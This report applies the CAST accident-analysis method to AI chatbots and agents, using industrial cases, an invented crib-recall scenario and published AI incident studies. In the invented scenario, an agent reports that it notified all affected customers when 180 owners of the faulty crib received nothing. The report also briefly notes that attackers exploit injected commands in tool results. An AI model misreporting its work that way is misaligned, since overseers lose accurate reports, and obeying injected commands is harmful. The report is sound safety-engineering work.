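# Applying CAST to Failures of Language Models and AI Agents

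## How CAST explains an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) is a method for investigating accidents. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based it on STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), a theory of accidents she published in 2004 as *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*. According to STAMP, losses come from inadequate control over how a system behaves, and a broken part is only one of the ways control can be inadequate. A loss is any outcome that the people with a stake in the system find unacceptable, including pollution or a ruined reputation as well as deaths. A companion method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), uses the same theory to find hazards in a design before anything has gone wrong.

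CAST has been applied to the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, according to *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute have begun to use it on AI incidents, in *CAST for AI Systems* (2025).

### Working parts, exploding plant

Accident investigation developed around machines whose parts wear out. For example, a valve sticks, someone skips a step, and one event leads to the next until there is a fire. Investigators trace the chain back to its start, and engineers respond with stronger parts and extra barriers. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson accepts that parts still break but argues that this model no longer explains many modern losses, mainly because of software, which does not wear out. A program does what its developers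 built it to do, and a loss follows when that behavior is unsafe in the place where someone uses it.

Her example is the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Staff had briefly stopped a unit to replace its catalyst pellets and were restarting it, which meant warming the reactors with liquid ethylbenzene. Everyone believed that ethylbenzene did not react with the catalyst, but it did, and the reaction gave off gas. Liquid in a connected vessel then rose past its maximum level, so an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas, to keep the liquid out. This also trapped the gas. The operators kept heating, the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor burst. Every safety device had worked as designed until the vessels gave way.

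Leveson looks for whatever was supposed to keep the pressure within limits and asks why it could not. An investigator looking for a broken part would find little here except that the operators added heat when the reactor was already too hot and did not respond to alarms.

Leveson's contrast with older methods is a little too neat. Wong and Pawlicki (2025) point out in *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* that the "Swiss cheese" model of 1990 already treats bad training and thin staffing as holes in an organization's defenses. In their view, the model lacks influence that runs both ways. Hospital staff may act unsafely because management wrote a flawed procedure, and management may have written it because staff had under-reported earlier unsafe acts. These influences form a loop, so there is no first event as there would be in a chain. *System Safety and Artificial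 Intelligence* (2022) extends Leveson's criticism to AI, arguing that event chains draw attention to technical faults and operator errors and away from the organization around them.

### The control loop

STAMP borrows its basic unit, the control loop, from control engineering. In this loop, a controller is a person, organization or program that acts on a process to keep it within limits. The controller uses control actions, such as commands, rules or settings, and receives feedback about what the process is doing. It also needs a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. A person's process model is a mental model, while a program's may be a few variables. The International Civil Aviation Organization's *Guidance on STPA* (2024) illustrates the loop with a thermostat, which senses the temperature of a room and runs the heating to reach a target. If that thermostat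 is mounted above a radiator, the room stays cold even though every part works, because the thermostat senses air that is warmer than the rest of the room.

A hazard is a state of the system, such as a runaway reaction, that leads to a loss under unfavorable conditions. A safety constraint is a limit, such as a maximum pressure, that must hold for the system to stay out of that state. Wong and Pawlicki explain that a controller needs an appropriate goal, a way to change the process, an adequate model of the process, and a way to find out its current state in order to enforce a safety constraint.

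Wrong process models explain a good deal of behavior that otherwise looks careless. In her textbook, *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson reexamines an official report on a chemical tank that overflowed and injured several workers. The control-room operator had commanded a valve to close, and his panel showed it closed. But the valve had no position sensor, so the panel showed only that the command had been sent. The flow meter read zero, and a colleague at the tank had seen no flow. The alarm that should have sounded at 7.5 feet was not working, and the operator did not know this. When an alarm set at a higher level did sound, he assumed it was false, because alarms of that kind went off falsely about once a month, and he turned to a problem elsewhere in the plant. Almost all the evidence he had indicated that the tank was not filling.

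Controllers form a hierarchy in which operators answer to plant managers, managers to a corporate office, and companies to regulators. At each level, control actions go down and feedback comes up. A diagram of this hierarchy is called the control structure. In STAMP, risk depends on how well the whole hierarchy can enforce the constraints, whereas older methods multiply the probability of a failure by its severity.

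### What, how and why

Leveson sorts causes into three levels. The lowest is *what* happened, meaning the events and physical mechanisms. At Moerdijk, these were the reaction, the trapped gas and the burst vessel.

The next level up is *who and how*, the conditions that directly produced the events. The Moerdijk reactors had too few temperature sensors to detect hotspots. The automated control system was set up for normal operation and gave the operators almost no help during start-up. The operators also had no reading of how fast the temperature was rising, so they thought the reactor was warming too slowly and added heat.

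The top level is *why*, the systemic factors that let such conditions arise and persist. Scientists had once shown that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene. Its composition then changed over the years and nobody tested it again, although the change had already led to similar incidents at other Shell installations. (Engineers call the process of reviewing such changes "management of change".) Operators without the necessary experience wrote the start-up instructions, and no safety expert reviewed them. Dutch inspectors mostly confirmed that the company had the right procedures on paper and did a few spot checks.

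Leveson expects the broadest benefit from dealing with systemic causes, because a cause such as an untested change of material could contribute to many accidents, whereas the events at Moerdijk will probably never recur in the same order. Systemic causes are also the hardest to establish from someone else's report. The Dutch Safety Board did not explain why the control system lacked a start-up mode or an emergency stop, and Leveson acknowledges that some of the reasons for management's role in the accident can only be guessed. Investigators who had her questions could have asked the designers.

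### The five steps

Current descriptions divide CAST into five steps. Leveson's 2012 textbook lists nine, with much the same content, and she does not require an analyst to finish one step before starting the next.

The analyst first **assembles basic information** by drawing a boundary around the system under study, stating the loss, the hazard and the safety constraints, and listing the proximal events, which are those shortly before and during the loss. In its guide adapting CAST to service outages, the software company Red Hat advises keeping conclusions and blame out of the timeline of events and including open questions in it.

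The analyst uses the event list to understand the physical process and find questions to ask, but Leveson says that the event chain "does not provide the most important causality information." The training case in *Engineering a Safer World*, a fictional chemical plant named Citichem, has 26 events, starting with rain that gets into a storage tank. In the seventh, staff move the level transmitter from the spare tank to the main one. A CAST analyst asks questions that the list can't answer, such as why the plant had no replacement in stock, what its policy was on disabling safety equipment, and how the manager who agreed to the swap judged the risk. Someone reading the list as an explanation would call the swap a link in the chain and recommend that staff never do it again.

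**Modeling the control structure** is the next step. The analyst draws a diagram showing each controller's responsibilities, the control actions it can take, and the feedback it was supposed to receive. For every constraint, the analyst looks for a controller that was responsible for enforcing it, and sometimes finds none. Engineers who have already done an STPA can reuse its diagram. Wong and Pawlicki would even let a team skip the diagram if it understands the system well and has another good way to document how the system behaves.

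The main step in CAST is to analyze each component's part in the loss, working up from the physical equipment. For each controller, the analyst records its responsibilities, its role in the loss, what it believed, and the context in which its action made sense at the time. For human decision-makers, Wong and Pawlicki ask how the person chose what to do, what they knew or believed about the situation and how they came to believe it, what information they had or needed, and what else would have changed the decision.

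Lecture slides from 2016, MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, work through an analysis by Paul Nelson, a Comair pilot, of the crash of Comair Flight 5191. In 2006 its crew took off from the wrong runway at Lexington, Kentucky, one too short for their aircraft. Nelson found no physical failure at all. Four of the controllers look like this:

| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Belief | Context |
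|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight crew | Taxi to the planned runway and take off from it | Went to runway 26 instead of 22; did not check signs or compass heading against it | They were on runway 22, and their airport chart was accurate | Darkness, lost sleep, runways that looked alike, a taxi route that differed from the chart |
| Tower controller | Monitor aircraft on the ground and direct them clearly | Gave a non-specific taxi instruction; cleared the flight for takeoff at the wrong runway; left some local notices off the recorded broadcast for pilots | The flight had reached runway 22 | One person doing both tower and radar work, short of sleep |
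| Airline | Give crews all the information they need | Left a local notice out of the flight papers, though the airport had faxed it | The recorded broadcast would carry local notices | Bankruptcy |
| Airport authority | Mark taxiway changes clearly | Changed a taxiway with minimal signs; set up no channel for feedback from pilots | Official notices would explain the chart's errors, and confused pilots would report them | Full compliance in the last three federal inspections |

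The context column guards against hindsight bias. Once analysts know the outcome, they can always name a better decision easily, but writing that someone "should have" made it doesn't explain why they didn't. The report on the overflowing tank suggested that the operator could have called up trend data and detected the flow. Leveson replies with the safety researcher Sidney Dekker's distinction between data that are available somewhere and data that a busy person could observe. The trend data were available, but the operator had no reason to look for them. CAST analysts also avoid the phrase "failure to" because it assigns blame.

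After the components, the analyst looks for **flaws of the control structure as a whole**, which no single row of such a table would show. At Lexington, the airline and the airport authority each relied on a channel that did not reach the crew. The airline counted on the recorded broadcast to pass on local notices, but the tower left some of them out. The airport authority counted on the notice system to make up for inaccurate charts. Staffing went wrong in a similar way. Federal officials had said that two controllers should be on duty but never made this official policy, and the tower's managers took it for a preference. Analysts also look for controllers whose commands conflict. When two aircraft collided near Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, the on-board warning system and the air traffic controller had issued contradictory instructions. Analysts also look for safeguards that weaken over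 time without anyone noticing.

The last step, **designing improvements**, produces recommendations and a plan for carrying them out and monitoring whether they work. The tank report recommended reinforcing the operators' duty to respond to alarms. Leveson would instead show them the valve's actual position and the level in the tank. Wong and Pawlicki likewise consider training a weak remedy, and before anyone repeats it, they want to know why the earlier training had no effect.

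How much CAST improves on other methods in practice is less clear. Wong and Pawlicki report that in health care comparisons, CAST identifies more causal factors than root cause analysis. This favors CAST, but a longer list of causes does not by itself make a hospital safer. They still see value in an experiment that would give several trained teams equal access to the facts and weigh what each learned against the effort. Practitioners also find control structures hard to understand and draw. A small analysis can still produce useful findings, as one published study of a medication error did with just two levels of control, close to the front line.

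### Models, prompts, operators and agents

Applying these steps to AI requires a few more terms. A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities it computes from the text so far. The choice usually involves chance, so the same request can produce different answers. The developer is the organization that trains the model, by adjusting billions of numbers until the output is acceptable, and later updates it. Nobody writes out the model's behavior as rules that an investigator could read. The operator, sometimes the same company, builds a product on the model. For example, a hotel chain that puts a chatbot on its website is an operator. The chain writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each guest's messages, telling it to discuss only the chain's own hotels. The prompt makes some answers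 much more likely than others but cannot rule any out, because the model receives it as text, just like the guest's messages. If the chain connects the model to its booking database, so that software carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, the chatbot becomes an agent, which is a language model that takes actions through tools. Tool permissions are technical limits on those actions, set outside the model. If the chatbot's database account can add bookings but not delete them, a deletion will fail whatever text the model produces.

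## Drawing the control structure of a chatbot or an agent

The hotel chain and its booking agent form a small control structure. The chain controls the agent through the system prompt and permissions, the agent controls the bookings, and each gets information back from what it controls. Real incidents involve more parties, and the analyst has to identify them and decide where each belongs in the structure.

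In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) start from the safety constraints, draw a few large boxes, and add detail later. For each controller, they work out its responsibilities, the control actions these require, what the controller must know to choose among those actions, and what feedback would supply that knowledge. For example, an aircraft's brake computer has to pulse the brakes during a skid, so it must detect when the aircraft is skidding, which requires wheel speed readings.

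The same questions apply to the hotel chain. It must ensure that its agent cancels only bookings that guests want cancelled. It can edit the system prompt, narrow the agent's permissions or switch the agent off. To choose among these, it needs to know whether the agent is cancelling the wrong bookings. That would take something like a daily comparison of cancellations with guests' requests. If nobody at the chain makes that comparison, the analyst can identify the gap without reading any logs.

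### The controllers

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson draws two hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. An aircraft manufacturer must tell airlines which operating conditions it assumed in its safety analysis, and the airlines must report how the aircraft performs. AI products have a similar split between developer and operator. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also stacks control loops from the AI up through management to regulators.

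A typical chatbot or agent has the following controllers, though a real product will lack some of them and have others not listed here. Saying that software "believes" something means only that the software has stored or computed it.

| Controller | What it controls | Control actions | Feedback | What it must believe correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators and courts | Developers and operators | Laws, standards, fines, rulings | Incident reports, company disclosures, complaints, lawsuits | Which systems are in use and what harm they cause |
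| Developer's leadership | The developer's own teams | Budgets, safety policy, launch decisions | Test summaries, incident reports, usage figures | How much the tests prove about a new model |
| Training team | The model's general behavior | Training data, scoring of answers, new versions | Test results, user ratings, sampled conversations | Whether behavior in tests matches behavior in use |
| Safety team | Releases, and models already in use | Tests, advice against a launch, monitoring rules, shutdown | Test results, monitoring alerts, outside reports | Which harmful behaviors its tests and monitors would miss |
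| Operator | The product | Choice of model, system prompt, tool permissions, approval steps, switching off | Logs, complaints, its own tests | What the model usually does under this prompt, and what the tools allow |
| User | The model, within one conversation | Requests, corrections, approvals, stopping | Replies, previews, reports of finished actions | Whether the replies are true, and what the agent has really done |
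| Model | Databases, mailboxes and whatever else its tools reach | Tool calls | Tool results, error messages | Which records the user means, and whether the last command worked |
| Permission software | The model's tool calls | Allowing a call, blocking it, or holding it for approval | The requested command | Which account is making the call, and what rights it has |

The system prompt has no row because it is one of the operator's control actions. Affected people who are not users have no row either, because they cannot command anything. They belong at the bottom of the diagram, next to the databases and mailboxes, and their complaints and lawsuits give feedback to the controllers above them. Courts share a row with regulators because, as Leveson observes, people tend to turn to the legal system where no regulator has authority.

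Some flaws are visible as soon as the diagram is drawn. Leveson and Thomas mention controllers that give commands without the feedback they need to choose them well, and people who receive feedback but cannot act on it. A hotel receptionist who hears every complaint about the agent but cannot stop it would be an example of the second flaw.

### Parts that belong in more than one place

The model is both a controller and a controlled process. Aircraft automation has the same two roles, since it takes commands from the pilots and gives commands to the engines and flaps. Barrett and colleagues also assign both roles to AI. The developer controls the model, so the analyst asks what behavior the training encouraged and what the tests measured. The model controls the database it edits, so the analyst also asks what text the model had received when it wrote the command and what the database returned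 afterwards. An analyst who asked only about training would treat every loss as a defect of the model, even when the database had returned the wrong record.

A chatbot without tools is harder to place in the control structure because it only produces text for someone to read. Leveson and Thomas distinguish control from influence. Control involves a goal, usually some supervision, and authority. A pilot who declares an emergency prompts air traffic controllers to act, but the declaration counts as feedback because pilots have no authority over controllers. By this test, a chatbot's reply to a hotel guest is information for the guest to act on. A false reply can still do harm by giving the guest a wrong picture of her booking, and she may turn up at a full hotel. Analysts need not spend long on such placements. If they draw a command as feedback by mistake, they will usually find the same problem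 when they later look for missing or late feedback.

Tool results are feedback too, even when a web page or database record contains a command. OpenAI has published an order of priority for the instructions its models receive. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarizes the order as platform, developer, user, then default guidelines, with untrusted data ignored by default. But the model receives both commands and data as text, and attackers exploit this.

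The user has three roles. She gives the model instructions, which makes her a controller. She also supplies feedback, and when she rates an answer, her rating may bypass the operator and go straight to the training team. (Leveson and Thomas allow arrows to skip levels.) She may also be the person who comes to harm. CAST analysts need to keep these roles separate because they ask what a controller believed and could have done, but ask whose job it was to protect a person who was harmed. A stop button nominally makes the user a controller, but it gives her little control if she learns what the agent did only after it has finished. When an agent is used inside a company, different people usually have these roles. An employee gives the instructions, and the customers who suffer the consequences may never have seen the agent.

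One company can fill several boxes. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so it is both developer and operator. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company's published rules describe the model and not the entire product, which also includes memory, monitoring and the enforcement of usage policies. The boxes should stay separate even when one company fills them all, because a training team and a product team see different data and can misunderstand each other as easily as two companies can.

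Companies use different terms for these roles, which adds some confusion. OpenAI calls the businesses that build products on its models "developers", while this report calls them operators. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also calls them operators, and lists three "principals" for Claude to help: Anthropic itself, the operators and the end users.

### Instructions and enforced limits

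Leveson and Thomas write that a control structure "does not assume obedience." The arrow from air traffic control to a flight crew means that controllers can send instructions, not that the instructions will arrive, be correct or lead the pilots to comply. The arrow from the operator's system prompt to the model has the same meaning. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, quotes a line from the system prompt of Claude Opus 4.5 that tells the model always to answer without bullet points, headers and similar formatting when a person asks for that. The line shows what Anthropic wants, but someone would have to count answers to find out how often the model complies.

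Developers train their models to give some instructions priority over others. OpenAI, for example, has hard rules that neither operators nor users may override, and defaults that they may. This ranking is a product of training, and OpenAI acknowledges that training may lag behind the written rules and cannot cover every situation. It also acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. Even a top-ranked rule is therefore an instruction that the model will only probably follow. The probability may be very high, but an agent that makes a million tool calls will also meet very rare cases.

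A tool permission works differently, and is close to what Leveson calls a passive control, which protects people just by being there. Her example is a high-power electrical outlet behind a door, with the circuit running through the door so that opening it breaks the circuit. An active control for the same outlet would need a sensor to detect the open door and a device to cut the power in time, and either could fail. A database account without the right to delete is close to the wired door. Software still has to check the account's rights, but the check does not depend on anyone or anything recognizing that a particular deletion is dangerous.

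A filter that reads outgoing emails for personal data is an active control. It has to detect the data, interpret it and block the email. If the filter is itself a language model, its classification is also only probably correct. Companies may use "guardrail" for the prompt, the filter or the permission, so an analyst who sees the word in a company's statement should find out which of them it refers to.

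Permissions are coarse. An agent that handles cancellations needs permission to cancel bookings, and that permission also lets it cancel the wrong one. Preventing this requires checking each cancellation against what the guest wants. The operator can rely on the model for this, add a person who approves each cancellation, or build a narrower tool, such as one that cancels only the booking whose confirmation code the guest has typed in. Permissions alone cannot mitigate every risk, and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) concedes the same about model behavior.

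When protection depends on two parties, each may assume the other is providing it. Leveson describes a Titan/Centaur rocket that failed, along with its satellite, because of a typo in the data loaded into the rocket's flight computer. Each group of developers thought another group was testing the software with the real data, but none was. The same mistake can easily happen with an AI product. The operator may assume the developer has trained the model to ask before it deletes anything, while the developer assumes the operator has restricted the account. The model cannot be expected to notice the gap because, as OpenAI writes, it rarely has information about the safeguards outside it.

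### Slow loops and fast loops

The loops in this structure run at very different speeds. Standards can take years to write, training a new model takes months, and rolling out a new version takes days. An operator can change a system prompt within minutes, and an agent makes a tool call every few seconds, or several in one second.

A control loop corrects an error only if feedback reaches the controller, the controller interprets it correctly, and the response takes effect before the loss. If an agent takes *r* actions per second and a correction takes *t* seconds, the agent takes about *r* × *t* actions before it is corrected. If an agent sends two emails a second and an employee needs ten minutes to notice a mistake and stop it, the agent will have sent 1,200 emails by then. If a team finds the mistake only by reading the log the next morning, fourteen hours later, it will have sent about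 100,000. Retraining the model may make the next such mistake less likely, but it can't stop any email in this run.

Slow controllers therefore have to act in advance. Leveson's usual remedy for delay is to delegate responsibility to a lower level that gets its information sooner. The operator might spend a week deciding that the agent may send only 50 emails an hour without approval, and the permission software can then enforce that cap on every call. The employee who needs ten minutes now lets through at most 50 wrong emails. Barrett and colleagues note that a human controller who is slower than an AI system may have to act on predictions, which may be poor if the AI is complex. This is a good argument for caps, which work whatever the reason for the unwanted emails.

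Parts of a system that change at different speeds can also get out of step with each other, which Leveson calls asynchronous evolution. The Ariane 5 rocket reused the Ariane 4's inertial reference software but flew a different trajectory. One of the software's assumptions no longer held, and the flight failed shortly after launch. In an AI product, the developer can replace the model within days while the operator keeps a system prompt that it wrote and tested for the old model. The same prompt may then have a different effect. A CAST timeline should therefore give the versions of the model, prompt and permissions in use on the day of the loss, and the date each last changed.

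OpenAI writes that it usually aims for its published Model Spec to be zero to three months ahead of the present. So when an investigator finds that a model broke one of the Spec's rules, OpenAI may not yet have trained that model to follow it.

### An invented case: the wrong crib

Suppose a furniture shop has to recall its Aspen crib because the side rail can come loose. The shop's agent can search the order database and send email. Its system prompt restricts each message to the customers it concerns. An employee asks the agent to warn everyone who bought the crib.

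The shop has sold two cribs under that name, and only the older one is faulty. The search tool returns at most 500 orders at a time, and the agent writes to every customer in the first batch. Of these customers, 380 own the newer crib and 120 own the faulty one. The other 180 of the 300 customers who bought the faulty crib get no warning. The agent reports that it has notified all affected customers, and the employee closes the task.

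The shop wants to avoid two losses: an injured child, and the money and trust it forfeits when customers throw away sound cribs. The hazard is that the shop's recall notices do not match its sales. Leveson and Thomas say a hazard should describe the state of the whole system, not the conduct of one component, and MIT OpenCourseWare gives the same hint to students doing their first CAST. "The agent emails the wrong customers" would be a poor description of the hazard because it would place the problem in the agent before anyone had investigated, and it would leave out the 180 customers who received no notice.

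The safety constraint is the reverse of the hazard, so every buyer of the faulty crib, and nobody else, must receive the notice. A second constraint applies once the hazard exists and requires the shop to detect and correct any mismatch between notices and sales within a day. Neither constraint specifies a solution, such as an approval step, because choosing one this early can keep people from seeing a better one.

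Next come the unsafe control actions, a tool from STPA that also helps in a CAST. Leveson and Thomas distinguish four types. A controller may omit an action that the situation requires, take an action that leads to a hazard, take it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stop it too soon or continue it too long. Each entry names the controller, the type, the action, the circumstances that make it unsafe, and the hazard. The circumstances have to be the real ones, and any false belief goes among the reasons. In the crib case, the controller is the agent and all four actions lead to the same hazard:

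| Type | What the agent does | Possible reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Sends no notice to a customer who bought the faulty crib | The search tool gives no sign that more than 500 orders exist; some telephone orders lack an email address |
| Provided | Sends the notice to a customer who bought only the newer crib | The cribs share a name; the employee gave no product number; the mail tool accepts any address |
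| Wrong time or order | Sends the notice before the manufacturer has confirmed which cribs are faulty | The employee asked too early; none of the agent's tools shows whether a recall is final |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | Continues the mailing after the employee has called it off | The employee's message waits until all 500 emails have gone out, which takes about four minutes |

The last type applies only to actions that have a duration, so the final row treats the whole mailing as one action. All four rows describe possible events in an STPA done before the shop starts using the agent, but by the time of a CAST, the events in the first two have happened. Investigators can still use the other two to find useful questions, such as whether anyone has ever tried to stop a mailing halfway.

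Leveson and Thomas maintain that the four types cover every unsafe control action, but the types fit language less neatly than brakes. A brake command has a few parameters, such as how hard to brake and on which side. An email has a recipient, a subject and every word of its text, and a mistake in any of them falls under "provided", so an analyst may need to split that row many times.

The handbook also warns against leaving the reasons as a list, because a list doesn't show how they combine. If the two cribs had had different names, the search would have found 300 orders, which would have fitted into one batch, and the limit of 500 would have done no harm. The final report added to the damage because it stated only that the work was done. If it had given the number of notices beside the number of faulty cribs sold, the employee would have seen 500 against 300. The valve panel at Leveson's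 chemical tank misled its operator in much the same way.

Fillingham, a co-author of Barrett's, points out in a blog post that accidents like the one at Moerdijk, in which every part works as designed, can also happen with AI agents. Whether the shop's model worked as designed is debatable, since a better one might have asked which Aspen crib the employee meant. But if the shop relies on the model to ask, children's safety depends on a behavior that is only probable.

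An enforced limit would prevent the wrong emails but not the missing ones. The shop could replace its mail tool with one that takes an order number, looks up the order and refuses to send a recall notice unless the order includes the faulty crib. That would have stopped all 380 wrong emails, but the 180 missing ones would still not have been sent, because a limit can block an action but not cause one. To catch missing notices, the shop needs feedback, such as a daily count of faulty cribs without a matching notice, and an employee whose job is to act on it. Even this count would not reveal a notice that the agent sent correctly but a spam filter hid. In that case the agent has taken no unsafe action, and only a reply from the customer would show that the warning had arrived.

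### Where to draw the boundary

Leveson and Thomas draw the boundary of a system around the parts its designers have some control over. The designers of a nuclear plant can control whether it releases radioactive material, but not the wind. Similarly, the shop can control who gets a notice, but not what customers do with it.

This rule gives different people different boundaries. The shop's engineers can change the mail tool but not the model's training, so in their own STPA they may reasonably treat the model as a part they bought. A CAST has to explain why none of the controls prevented the loss, so it must include everyone who could have enforced the constraint, including the developer. If it covered only the shop, the employee and the system prompt would get most of the attention. The opposite mistake is to add everyone who had any influence, even the developer's investors. A workable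 test is to include a party only if the analyst can name a control action that the party could have taken and that bears on the constraint.

Some of the boxes inside the boundary will stay partly empty, because investigators rarely have access to every company involved. They should mark the empty cells as unknown. Otherwise, readers cannot tell whether an empty feedback cell means that the developer received no feedback, which is a finding about the accident, or only that the investigator never saw the feedback.

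### How much detail the model needs

In *Using System Theoretic Process Analysis to Advance Safety in LLM-enabled Software Systems*, Schulker (2024) of the Software Engineering Institute shows how a more detailed control structure can help locate a fault. He analyzed a proposed system for answering questions about military planning orders, each of which can exceed 100 pages. He separated the embedding model (which turns text into numbers that software can compare), the component that retrieves relevant records, the language model that writes the answer, and the person who oversees the output. Only four of the 17 unsafe control actions he identified belong to the language model. In a diagram with one box labelled "AI", an answer based on the wrong records would look like the language model's mistake.

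Dividing a box is worthwhile where someone can record what passes between the parts, or can change one part without changing the others. The inside of a language model hardly meets either condition. Barrett and colleagues list inscrutability among the problems of sensing. They consider mechanistic interpretability, which means trying to work out what a model's internal computations do, more appropriate during development than during operation. Leveson cites a principle of systems theory that no control system performs better than its measuring channel. An investigator of an ordinary incident would have no measuring channel for a box labelled "goals" inside the model.

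It is usually better to draw the model as a single box and record its version, its settings, and all its inputs and outputs, including the full text it received, its tool calls and their results. Any reasoning the model wrote out or explanation it gave afterwards is also output, which may contain useful clues but is not a record of the model's inner state.

Investigators then have to infer the model's process model from this record, and several inferences may fit. The shop's agent emailed the owners of both cribs. Its computation may not have distinguished the two products, or it may have distinguished them, but its training had favored warning too many people over warning too few. Either explanation fits the emails. The shop can still rerun the request many times in a test copy of the system, with and without the product number. If the wrong emails become rare when the number is included,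 the shop has found a control that works, though it still won't know what happened inside the model.

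## What published systems-theoretic studies of AI have found

Searches of research preprints and the wider web, up to December 2026, found no full CAST of an incident involving a chatbot or an AI agent. One may still exist, since such searches could easily miss a conference talk or a company's internal report. Analysts have published CASTs of a hospital's risk score and of a naming error on Google Maps, but neither involved a language model. Others have applied STPA and related methods to systems that contain language models, but those studies look for hazards in a design rather than explain an actual loss.

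### A hospital's risk score

In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh and Schulker (2025) coded 100 incidents by loss and hazard. The incidents came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. They selected cases in which someone suffered or narrowly escaped a tangible harm, such as injury or property damage.

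The 100 incidents involved seven kinds of loss and 14 hazards. The most common losses were deaths or injuries and property damage, mainly from AI systems that move, such as vehicles. A common hazard was failing to keep a minimum distance from something else. People also lost their freedom, income or benefits, mainly because of software that supports decisions in courts, social services and workplaces.

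Walsh and Schulker conclude that the losses and hazards are not specific to AI, although the unsafe control actions and remedies may be. This should save work for anyone analyzing a chatbot, because they can start from hazards that safety engineers already know. The frequencies are less informative because the database contains only what people reported, and a filter for tangible harm will include car crashes more reliably than bad advice whose effects are hard to trace.

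The CAST covers incident 124, which involved a health system's care program for patients with complex needs. The program was too expensive to admit everyone who might benefit, so a machine-learning model gave each patient a risk score. Patients above the 97th percentile entered automatically, and those above the 55th went to a doctor for evaluation. Developers had trained the model on past insurance claims to predict future costs, which they used as a substitute for medical need. But some groups use fewer essential medical services than their health requires, so their claims understate their need. A later analysis found that Black patients in the program were significantly sicker than white patients with the same score, which suggests that other Black patients were wrongly left out.

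The hazard was that high-risk patients did not get into the program, and the loss was death or injury. Walsh and Schulker infer both from the disparity and do not trace the harm to any particular patient. They assign these roles to the four controllers:

| Controller | Responsibility | Role in the loss | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators | Distribute medical resources effectively | Approved a model that predicted an imperfect substitute for need | Could not see how the model worked; had no feedback on its effectiveness in use |
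| Machine-learning engineers | Build a model that distributes resources effectively | Chose the imperfect substitute | Knew little of the medical and social context; had no better measure of need; had no feedback from use |
| Model | Assign patients with complex needs to the program | Did not assign some of them | Predicted future claims instead of future needs |
| Doctors | Assign patients with complex needs to the program | Did not assign some of them | The model made assignments automatically; they trusted it; their own assignments had a similar bias |

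Walsh and Schulker find that nobody in the control structure knew how the model's decisions were turning out. Administrators and doctors knew things about patients that could have improved the model, but they did not know how it calculated the scores. The model also had a lot of authority. It could instead have made recommendations to doctors or audited their decisions, but Walsh and Schulker point out that either role would help only if the doctors did not share the model's bias.

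They make four recommendations. The health system should include medical experts and diverse panels in designing and reviewing the model. Engineers should train it to predict something closer to health, such as the number of active chronic conditions. Someone should publish the model's decisions, without patients' names, so that doctors and patients can see trends between groups. Finally, the health system should explore other ways to divide the work between the model and the doctors.

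The analysis would be stronger with evidence from the people involved. According to the table, the engineers had no better measure of need, yet the second recommendation proposes one. Such evidence could show whether the count of chronic conditions was unavailable at the time or nobody thought of it. It is also doubtful that the engineers were ignorant of the social context. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, discuss the same model and write that its developers were explicitly concerned about bias. If so, an investigator would want to know why they thought cost was a safe choice. The control structure includes no one above the administrators and engineers, so it cannot explain what executives or regulators did.

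Still, this is the closest published work to a CAST of a chatbot incident, because it applies all five steps to a real AI incident. The system was much simpler than a chatbot. It produced one number per patient, which an analyst could compare with the patients' health, whereas a chatbot's free text is harder to check. But developers of language models also train on imperfect substitutes for what they want, such as users' ratings, and a CAST would have to examine where the ratings and the real goal diverged.

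### A naming error on Google Maps

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) compares a CAST with an ordinary root cause analysis of the same Google Maps error. This comparison makes the case useful even though no AI model made the error. For a time, Google Maps showed the word "(balance)" after the names of some US cities. The word came from a US Census dataset, in which Indianapolis appears as "Indianapolis city (balance)". Users noticed, staff corrected some names by hand, and engineers eventually rolled back the dataset.

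The root cause analysis identified two causes. The tool for evaluating new datasets could not detect wrong city names, and the policy for importing datasets did not specify which states to check. The specialists who evaluated the data had picked states ad hoc and missed the six that contained misnamed cities. The remedies included flagging special characters such as brackets, always checking prominent cities, and forming a team to review datasets that could have a large impact.

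Barroso criticizes the reasoning behind such a list, which assumes that the dataset would have failed its evaluation if the specialists had checked the right states. Managers might have overruled the specialists. Where an analyst stops is also subjective. The analyst could go back another step and ask whether a specialist in New York knows enough to evaluate data about Washington State. Barroso thinks people tend to stop at an event that is familiar, that they can do something about, or that is politically acceptable to blame.

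Barroso's CAST analysis looks at what each team believed. The team that wrote the import policy thought the policy would catch any problem in the Census data. Earlier datasets had been uniformly distributed, so a few states were presumably a fair sample of the rest, and the team had never imported Census data with city information. The engineers took a long time to roll back the dataset because they believed they didn't need to. They did not know how widespread the problem was, and it was unclear whether they or the import team were responsible for it. Barroso also identifies the growth of datasets over the years as a systemic factor that weakened the controls around them.

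CAST added the slow rollback, which neither root cause covers. The import team's belief that each dataset would resemble the last is also a more useful finding than the missing policy. A check for brackets will catch the next "(balance)", but a team that still holds that belief will miss other kinds of error too. Barroso exaggerates when he calls root cause analysis "technical only", since one of its two causes was a policy gap and one of its remedies was a new review team. He also did the CAST after the root cause analysis, so some of what it added may have come from taking a second look rather than from the method.

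Barroso could describe what Google's teams believed, but users who complained on Reddit could not have learned this from the map. Outsiders who analyze a chatbot incident are usually in the same position as those users.

### Looking for hazards in advance

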